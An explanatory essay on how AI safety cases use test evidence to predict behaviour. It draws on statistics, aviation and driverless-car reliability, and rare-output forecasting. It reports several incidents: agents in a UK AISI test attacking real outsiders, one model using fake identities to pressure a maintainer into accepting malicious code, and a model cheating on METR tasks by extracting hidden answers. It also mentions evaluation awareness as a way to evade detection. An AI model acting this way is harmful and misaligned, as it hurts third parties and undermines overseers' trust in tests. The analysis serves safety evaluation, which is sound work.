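# Evidence standards for AI safety cases that rely on predicted behaviour

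## What a safety case claims when it rests on a prediction

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that using a system for a particular purpose would be acceptably safe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, and it later spread to oil and gas, rail, aviation and defence. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s contributed to its adoption. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that critics came to think fixed design rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their own systems. With a safety case, the developer instead explains why it thinks the system is safe, a reviewer looks for flaws in the reasoning, and a board or regulator decides.

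For an AI model, those reasons usually include a forecast. Engineers specify an aircraft control system before they build it, and they can count on the same input to produce the same output. Developers of a large language model discover what it can do after they have trained it, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), and its behaviour changes with the wording of a prompt, further training and the software around it. A developer who wants to release the model therefore has to infer from tests how it will behave in untested conditions.

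### Claim, argument, evidence, defeater

In an invented example, a company wants to sell a coding agent, an AI model that works unsupervised for hours on a customer's software and has internet access. The claim in its safety case is that the agent, when customers use it, will not attack computers or people outside its task. The evidence is logs from trial runs on simulated networks. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. Here, it is that the trials gave the agent at least as much occasion to misbehave as customers' work will, so its good conduct in the trials should carry over.

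Developers easily leave out the argument linking evidence to claim, because the evidence seems sufficient without it. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework in which test evidence alone, with no reasoning, supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The logs record only what happened in the trials, so any prediction about behaviour outside them depends on the missing reasoning.

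A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it. A log in which the coding agent broke into a stranger's server would defeat the claim outright. If a reviewer shows instead that the trial tasks were easier than customers' tasks, the claim may still be true, but the logs no longer give much reason to believe it.

A complete safety case also states its scope and an acceptance criterion. The scope is the version of the system, the users and the conditions for which the argument holds. The acceptance criterion is the level of risk, fixed in advance, below which deployment is allowed. In a purely illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the criterion at a yearly probability below one in ten million of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The sketch's scope also includes a forecast, because it allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts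 and software around the model, after which the developer must write a new case.

Safety engineers have objected that AI developers rely too heavily on testing at release. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. They want an AI safety case to cover the system's whole life, including the choice of training data and methods. The objection seems right, but this wider case would add evidence while still relying on the same kind of inference. A developer who filters hacking manuals out of the training data, for example, still has to predict what the finished model will do without them.

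### What a model can do, tends to do, and how often

The claim about the coding agent could rest on three different predictions, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

A prediction of capability is about what an agent could do if it tried. A developer who relies on one makes an inability argument, for example that the agent is safe because it lacks the skill to break into a defended server. This argument holds only while the agent lacks that skill. Capability testers look for a model's best performance, so they switch off its safety filters and give it generous access to tools.

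Propensity is what an agent tends to do when it has a skill and nobody has told it to use that skill. In July 2026, a capability test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally produced evidence about propensity. AISI staff had set several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network to measure their skill, but some of the agents took action against real people and organisations on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone.

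Asking a model about its intentions is a poor substitute for watching what it does. AISI (2026) went back to the incident in October to examine how Mythos 5, the Anthropic model behind most of it, came to act as it did. The researchers put the model back into the situation and either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. According to the Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model acknowledged the harm when asked but attacked anyway. Telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often.

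Good behaviour in tests can also mislead. Writing about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said it might be more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. One way a model could do this is by recognising that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

The remaining prediction is of frequency: how often the behaviour will occur across all the model's use. It depends on the model's propensity in each kind of situation and on how common each kind is in the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs and situations that the model meets in real use. Suppose that the coding agent attacks an outsider in one ordinary task in a million, but in 20% of tasks that it cannot solve by legitimate means, and that such tasks make up one in a thousand. The overall rate is then

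0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.20 ≈ 0.0002,

or about one task in 5,000, and nearly all of it comes from the impossible tasks. A developer who tested only ordinary work would be wrong by a factor of 200. At a million tasks a day, the agent would attack somebody about 200 times daily.

### A rate from 122 runs

AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models, and an agent took unsanctioned action in 10 of those runs, or 8.2%. If the company with the coding agent had only these runs to go on and offered 8.2% alone as its prediction of what will happen in use, it would be making a point forecast, a single value with no range around it.

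An interval is a range of values compatible with the data at a stated level, commonly 95%. For a proportion, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. Write p̂ for the observed share and n for the number of runs. The interval then contains every true rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The 95% interval includes every rate under which a result like the observed one would be unsurprising. For 10 in 122, it runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. The "95%" means that if the whole exercise were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

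That holds only if the runs are independent, and the range describes customers' use only if the runs resemble that use. Both conditions are doubtful here.

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and AISI found that later agents discovered and used them. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions but warned that they were not separate incidents, since most arose from one sustained line of activity. Runs that influence one another provide less information than the same number of independent runs, though nobody knows how much less. If the 122 runs were equivalent to only 61 independent ones, the same 8.2% would have an interval of about 3.6% to 17.8%.

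The pooled figure also combines models with very different rates. Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, which made 43 in total, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. Its rate was therefore 21%, with a Wilson interval of roughly 11% to 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol had one such run in 35, and the other five models had none in 44. A customer deploys a particular model, and 8.2% is not a good estimate of the rate for any of them.

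AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and actions. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task had no solution within its limits. These conditions probably raised the rate above what ordinary customers would see, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is" elsewhere. The rate also depends on where a run starts. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the exercise from a particular moment in a transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, against 0–13% for three other models. So 21% and 83% can both be accurate for the same model in the same exercise, because they were measured from different starting points.

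The behaviour appeared in AISI's runs, whereas tail risk comes from events too rare to appear in ordinary testing but severe or frequent enough to matter in use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations for cases in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The search found three, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. A test of 122 runs would have had about a 0.3% chance of catching even one event that rare, and finding none would have set only a loose upper limit on the rate.

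Anthropic then found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, a rate about 2,500 times lower than one in 47,000. The rate fell because the search covered more transcripts, not because the model became safer, so anyone who quotes a rate for a rare event has to justify the choice of denominator. The wider set included training environments and many evaluations outside cybersecurity, and much of it may have given the model no outside system to attack.

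The missed transcripts also matter because a search that finds no failures is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found failures if there were any. For this reason, AISI wants developers to argue separately that their search was reliable, as it explains in its plans for research on safety cases.

### Uncertainty that an interval leaves out

An interval does not account for doubt about the measurement itself. In AISI's exercise, readers can at least agree on what counts as an attack on a stranger. METR had a harder time in June 2026, when it tried to measure how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was at software work. It uses a measure called the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes successfully half the time. It does not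 measure how long the agent can keep running.

The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts, and the result hung on the decision:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
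| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Both of the other estimates exceed 40 hours, which a reader who saw only the top row would take for a cautious upper limit. The interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects the limited data under one scoring rule, and doesn't account for the possibility that the rule is wrong. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A model's propensities can also make a test of its capability unreliable. Because this model tended to cheat, METR could not tell how much it was able to do honestly.

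Statisticians separate chance variation (aleatory uncertainty) from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Even if the true rate of bad runs in AISI's exercise were known to be 8.2%, the next 122 independent runs would typically produce anywhere from about 4 to 16 bad ones, and no research would remove that variation. Not knowing the true rate is a lack of knowledge, which more runs of the same exercise would reduce. More runs would not show whether the exercise resembles customers' use, which is also a lack of knowledge. The company needs a different kind of evidence for that, such as records of what customers ask the agent to do. A very large test can therefore give a narrow interval for the rate in the exercise while the company still knows almost nothing about the rate in deployment.

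### Who must prove the claim, and how firmly

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a claim, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Buhl and colleagues put it on the developer, so the reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The standard of proof is how strongly the claim must be established, such as "more likely than not". The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which AISI quotes, requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case", which is demanding but sets no numerical threshold.

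AISI's figures show how the burden and standard of proof can change the outcome. Suppose that a very lenient regulator would accept the coding agent if it misbehaved in fewer than 5% of runs, and that everyone agrees to treat the 122 runs as good evidence. Suppose also that whoever bears the burden must show that the whole 95% interval, 4.5% to 14.4%, lies on their side of the limit. In a legal system that puts the burden on the company, the company fails because most of the interval is above 5%, and the agent stays off the market. In one where the regulator must prove the agent unacceptable, the regulator fails because the interval starts just below 5%, and the agent is allowed on the market. Under a lower standard of "more likely than not", the regulator would succeed even if it bore the burden, because the best estimate is 8.2%.

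The company might object that AISI's runs reveal nothing about how the model behaves for its customers, because the runs had open internet access and lacked filters. This is a fairly good defeater. It may be enough for the company to win if the regulator bears the burden of proof, because it removes the regulator's evidence. But if the company bears the burden, it loses, because the objection leaves it with no evidence.

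## What failure-free testing can show for aircraft software and driverless cars

Civil aviation has one of the strictest acceptance criteria in engineering. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, classes a failure as catastrophic if it would cause several deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Under its current guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), such a failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the entire service life of all aeroplanes of that type. This means an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, or less. Sassofia (2024), a firm that trains aviation staff, gives the same limit for the European rules.

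The figure is derived from a target for the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective is fewer than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate. This requirement is demanding but not absurd. A system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

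### The limit that a clean record sets

Suppose that a manufacturer tries to meet the requirement by testing alone, and that the system never fails. If the true probability of failure in each independent trial is p, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

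The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any failure rate above the limit would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For instance, if all 122 runs of the AISI hacking exercise had been free of failures, the upper limit would still have been 2.4%.

The manufacturer needs about 3 billion clean hours, or some 342,000 years on a single flight computer, to bring the limit down to one in a billion per hour. For a language model, 10,000 clean test runs leave a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 possible, which would produce 300,000 failures over a billion queries. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tester can't tell from those 10,000 runs. A tester who catches only half of the failures has to double the limit.

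In the same year as Littlewood and Strigini's paper, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would have to wait to see one failure. Their example in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so testing one specimen until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 specimens at once would still take 114 years, and they noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten specimens.

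Faster testing helps only some systems. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a single flight contains hundreds of thousands of chances to fail, and a tester has to reproduce them all. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A language model falls between these two cases. Developers can run many copies at once, and Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests that very large samples are feasible. But someone must also check whether each output was right, which often takes longer than producing it, and the test queries have to resemble what users will ask.

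### Debugging and backup systems

Engineers usually fix each fault as it appears in testing, and reliability growth models use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experimental program whose probability of failure per input had dropped from 98% after the first fix to under 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. The calculation extrapolates beyond the tested sample, as Anthropic's later forecasts of rare harmful outputs do. Even if the trend held exactly, the engineers could not find the remaining faults in time to fix them.

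Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a military-style command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing lengthened the average time to failure less than fourfold. Early testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the one it removed. Testing can give confidence in a repair only if the repaired program runs for a long time without failure, so the tester has to start the failure-free test again.

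Adding a backup program does not avoid the testing problem, because the two programs may not fail independently. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. But in experiments, separately written programs failed together more often than independence predicts, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Confirming independence at the required level would take the same impossible amount of testing. A developer who uses one AI model to watch another needs evidence of how often both go wrong on the same input, which separate error rates for the two models do not provide.

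### What a clean record should make someone believe

The 3/n limit describes how a test would turn out at different failure rates, not the probability that a system is safe. To get that probability, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian inference. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before the test, and revises it using the results.

Let λ be the failure rate per hour. The chance of t clean hours is e^(−λt). An assessor who has no idea what λ is might treat every value as equally plausible, which is called a uniform prior. After t clean hours, the revised distribution of λ has density t·e^(−λt). The probability that the system survives a further s hours is then the chance of survival at each rate, averaged over that distribution:

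P(no failure in the next s hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s).

When s equals t, the probability is one half. A thousand hours of testing without failure therefore justify only a 50% probability that the next thousand will also be failure-free. To justify the same probability for a billion hours, the system must first run for a billion hours of testing without failure.

The uniform prior treats absurdly high failure rates as no less likely than low ones, and Littlewood and Strigini conceded that this was unrealistic. They therefore asked how optimistic an assessor would have to be beforehand to conclude, from 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system had an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In their example, the assessor had to believe before the test that the chance was about 46%, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

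Such a belief could in principle come from the developer's past successes. But if a method has produced n very reliable systems in n attempts, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, the expected probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new system falls short. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

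Aviation regulators responded by not setting a numerical limit for software errors. The industry's software standard, which Littlewood and Strigini quoted, stated that no available method could estimate the probability of such errors with enough confidence. *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper, records that when Britain certified the Airbus A320, which relies on computers for flight control, the Civil Aviation Authority's head of avionics admitted that his staff could not fully verify its software. Where exhaustive testing is impossible, the FAA still directs makers of complex systems towards "development assurance", which means disciplined work on requirements, design and checking. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and warns that a calculated probability is generally not enough evidence by itself.

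Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements in an industry that otherwise treats risk numerically. Good practice probably makes software safer, but nobody can say by how much. They preferred to design the rest of the system so that less depends on the software, and cited British nuclear guidelines under which an assessor may never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

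Regulators can also begin by requiring evidence for only a short period of service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that about 1,000 test flights cannot support a prediction for the entire life of an aircraft type, when the A320 family alone had already made over 62 million flights. The tests may be enough for the first six months of service with a few aircraft, provided that the development work also gives some confidence that the software has no dangerous fault. Failure-free operation in those months then becomes evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. Short steps help because, under the formula t/(t + s), 1,000 failure-free hours give a 91% chance of no failure in the next 100, even with the uniform prior. A staged release of an AI model could work the same way, but only if the developer can spot a failure early and withdraw the model before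 the failure affects a larger group of users.

### Driverless cars before they have driven far

Driverless cars raise the problem in a milder form, because they are compared with human drivers. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, asked whether test driving could show that a car was safe enough. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than this. Kalra and Paddock estimated that if the cars do sometimes kill people, it would take about 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement over human drivers.

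Critics found faults in the details. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the estimates in billions of miles, from RAND and others, rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the formula for zero failures. Driverless Future says RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. On that site's figures, counting fatal crashes would raise the required distance by about 9%.

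A more basic objection is that RAND's method ignores everything engineers know about the car before it reaches the road. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a co-author of a rival approach, conservative Bayesian inference, argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that support some confidence in advance. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version of this approach that also handles records with failures.

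An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, and an assessor may invent details that no evidence supports in order to supply one. The conservative method asks the assessor for only three things: the engineers' target failure rate ε, the confidence θ that they achieved it, and a lower bound on any car's failure rate, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest final confidence that the true rate meets the required limit p.

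For a record without failures, the most pessimistic distribution has just two points. With probability θ the car exactly meets its target, and otherwise it only just misses the required limit, which makes the fault as hard as possible to notice in testing. After n clean miles, the confidence that the car meets the requirement is at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

In Zhao and colleagues' example, p is the human death rate and the engineers aim for a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the engineers met this target needs 69 million failure-free miles to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure.

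The prior belief can also work against the developer. If one death occurs, the same theorem raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under the most pessimistic distribution, a good car is now practically perfect and would almost never kill anyone, so the death counts heavily against the car being good. No number of miles without a death can support a claim stricter than the target ε, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it.

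The method makes its assumptions explicit, but assessors still need evidence for the 90% starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, the history of similar systems and, above all, simple safety subsystems that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. A language model has no such subsystem unless its developer builds one around it. Without one, the starting confidence depends on how much the assessor trusts the safety argument. The same problem arises in Google DeepMind's inability case.

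### What Waymo's 271 million miles prove

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now has nearly the mileage that RAND asked for. The distances it lists for its five operating areas total about 271 million miles through June 2026 with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer) and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse (55 fewer).

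These figures imply that human drivers would have had roughly 435 airbag crashes, while Waymo had about 78. If the human benchmark is exact and crashes are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 78% to 86%. For serious-injury crashes, the counts are roughly 58 and 3. That interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%, and one more such crash would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 93%. Even the low end of each range is a large improvement, so the driving record alone is now strong evidence that, on those roads, the cars are involved in far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

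Safety is much harder to show for deaths because they are rare. At the national rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over 271 million miles. Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, but even 271 million miles without a death would fall just short of RAND's threshold for showing that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are 95% safer would take about 5.5 billion miles without a death. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported for the end of 2025, driving that far would take 26 years, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

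Anyone who claims a 95% reduction in deaths must therefore argue that whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths. This is plausible because fatal crashes are often more violent versions of serious ones, but some deaths may come from unusual situations that rarely produce a minor crash first. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also noted that catastrophic crashes are rare and that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. RAND's national death rate also covers motorways and country roads, so it is only a rough benchmark for a city taxi.

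The strength of a driving record as evidence also depends on how detailed the log is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either lets a car continue or intervenes, and that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a hazard. In their invented log, the monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two of each kind. An assessor who saw only the total could not rule out that all four were missed hazards. They found that conclusions from such coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. Detailed data are also hard to obtain, because once a car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

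### What a software update does to the record

These calculations all assume that the car stays the same. Developers typically update the software while the miles accumulate, so Waymo's 271 million miles were probably driven by many versions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a claim only about the version that drove them, and that every version needs some road testing of its own. At 4 million miles a week, a version that lasted a month would cover about 17 million miles. Even if there were no deaths in those miles, the 3/n limit on its death rate would be 16 times the human average.

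Starting from zero after every update seems wasteful because most new versions resemble the old one, so Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a confidence that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles from their earlier example. An assessor who is certain that the update did no harm can transfer the whole record, and the new version needs no further driving. At 99% confidence, the new version must drive about 19 million clean miles. At 80%, it must drive about 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version needed.

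That last result follows from what the assessor has claimed to know, though it looks paradoxical. The assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met a very strict target, and claimed only that the new version was probably no worse, leaving a 20% chance that it was worse. More driving with the old version cannot remove this doubt, and beyond a certain point can increase it, because the better the old version looks, the more room there is for the new one to be worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar ceiling when a car moves to a different environment. With 200 clean trials in the new setting, adding 1,000 clean trials from the old one raised confidence from 84% to about 90%, where it levelled off.

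An update also reaches many cars at once, so a fault in it could cause a cluster of crashes that the average rate from earlier versions would not predict. The belief that a new version is no worse than the last is harder to defend for a language model than for a car with a modified braking routine. In Anthropic's replay of the AISI exercise, Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the three other models. Because models can differ this much, a developer who wants to count an old model's clean record as evidence for a new one needs separate evidence that the two behave alike.

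## Anthropic's forecasts of rare harmful outputs

In the calculations for aircraft and cars, each clean trial shows only that the system did not fail. Testing a language model can reveal more, because the model picks its words at random from probabilities that a tester can often compute or estimate. Two queries may both get harmless replies even though the chance of a harmful reply was 1% for one and one in a billion for the other. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tried the method on the company's Claude models.

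### How close a query comes to a harmful reply

The elicitation probability of a query, written p here, is the chance that the query makes the model produce a specified behaviour. It can be measured directly by sending the query many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) did this with 313 harmful requests and five safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each, 74% of the requests got at least one. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so a test with one reply per request would have rated the two models as equally safe. Many requests that get no harmful answer in a test still have a small but nonzero p.

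Sending every query thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly computed the probability that the model would give one exact harmful answer, which they wrote in advance. This requires only a single pass through the model. The result is lower than the chance of any harmful reply, because a model can give the same information in many other words. In further experiments, they measured the probability of one key word within the answer, or sampled whole replies and counted those that contained it.

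### Extending a straight line

Suppose that a developer has measured p for 1,000 queries and wants to know how high it will be for the worst of a million. The method has four steps:

1. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and covers the whole number line as p goes from 0 to 1.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability S for each, which is the share of all queries that score higher. For the third-highest of 1,000 scores, S is about 3 in 1,000.
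3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through the ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and read off the score.

The last step follows from the definition of S. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score S equals 1/n, whose logarithm is −log n, and therefore

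−log n = aQ(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues print their formula with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), an independent study of the method, gives the formula with a plus sign.

An invented example with only two points shows how the forecast works. In a test of 1,000 queries, the value of p that the top 1% of queries reach is one in a million, and the value that the top 0.1% reach is one in 10,000. Making the queries ten times rarer has moved p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, which shrinks the exponent by a third. A straight line in the score means that the exponent shrinks by a third again with every further factor of ten:

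| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

So the developer would expect the worst of a million queries to produce the harmful reply about 6.5% of the time. (With the misprinted sign, the answer would be 99.7%.) The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. Halving the second measurement, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, lowers the forecast to about 2.6%, and doubling it raises the forecast to about 13.6%. Using ten points instead of two makes the line somewhat more stable. But the ten highest of 1,000 scores still cover only the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the developer has to extend the line three times that distance further to reach 1 in a million.

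The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three families of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel, the survival probability at a high score x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β),

where μ and β are constants, and its logarithm is a straight line with slope −1/β. The theory does not say which family applies to a language model. Jones and colleagues argued for the Gumbel by analogy. A model's average error in predicting text falls along a regular curve as developers spend more computing power on training, and searching through more queries for the worst one is a little like training for longer. They offered this as intuition, so the case for the line depends on how well its forecasts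 do.

### Three ways to state the risk

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries in use, which was 6.5% in the example. It is a rough measure of how effective the best attack will be.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the developer finds where the line crosses that threshold. For a threshold of 50%, the line in the example gives about one query in 2.4 billion. Halving the second measurement changes this to one in nearly 100 billion, and doubling it changes it to one in 150 million. The forecast therefore varies by a factor of more than 600 between these two cases, compared with about five for the worst-query forecast.

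Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply when each of the n queries gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The aggregate risk can be high even if every p is low. The line in the example implies an average of about 1.3 harmful replies in a million queries and about a 73% chance of at least one, although the worst single query would probably get a harmless answer. Where one failure would be serious, the aggregate risk is the figure to use in a safety case.

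### How the forecasts compared with larger samples

For the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, they had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They then split the queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, made a forecast from each small set and compared it with the result on the large one. They forecast worst-query risk for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training.

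As a baseline they used a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so predicts the worst queries from typical ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so that an error of 1 means wrong by a factor of ten:

| What they forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
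| Misuse, aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The straight line clearly beat the baseline, but its error of 1.7 is still large, since it means that forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 50 on average. They came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The errors look smaller as plain differences in probability, which averaged under two percentage points, because the chance of one exact sentence is usually tiny. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error by 0.68, or nearly a factor of five.

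Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a better figure, with 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten. Anthropic also describes calculating the risk for millions of queries from a few thousand, which goes well beyond the experiments. Only the forecasts of aggregate risk went above 90,000 queries, and they reached 500,000 by reusing queries from the same pool of 100,000. A kind of query rarer than one in 100,000 would probably have been missing from the pool, and so from the results the researchers checked the forecasts against.

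Forecasts that are too low matter most for safety, and the straight line was too low 34% of the time, against 72% for the log-normal. Even a forecast that exactly matched Q(n) would be too low about 63% of the time, not half the time, as Jones and colleagues say of an unbiased method. This is because Q(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds, so the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The straight line's forecasts therefore ran distinctly high, which gave an accidental margin of safety in this experiment.

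A smaller experiment was closer to what a developer wants to know. The researchers sampled at least 100 whole replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those with the key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In cases where no test query had produced the key word more than half the time but some later query did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

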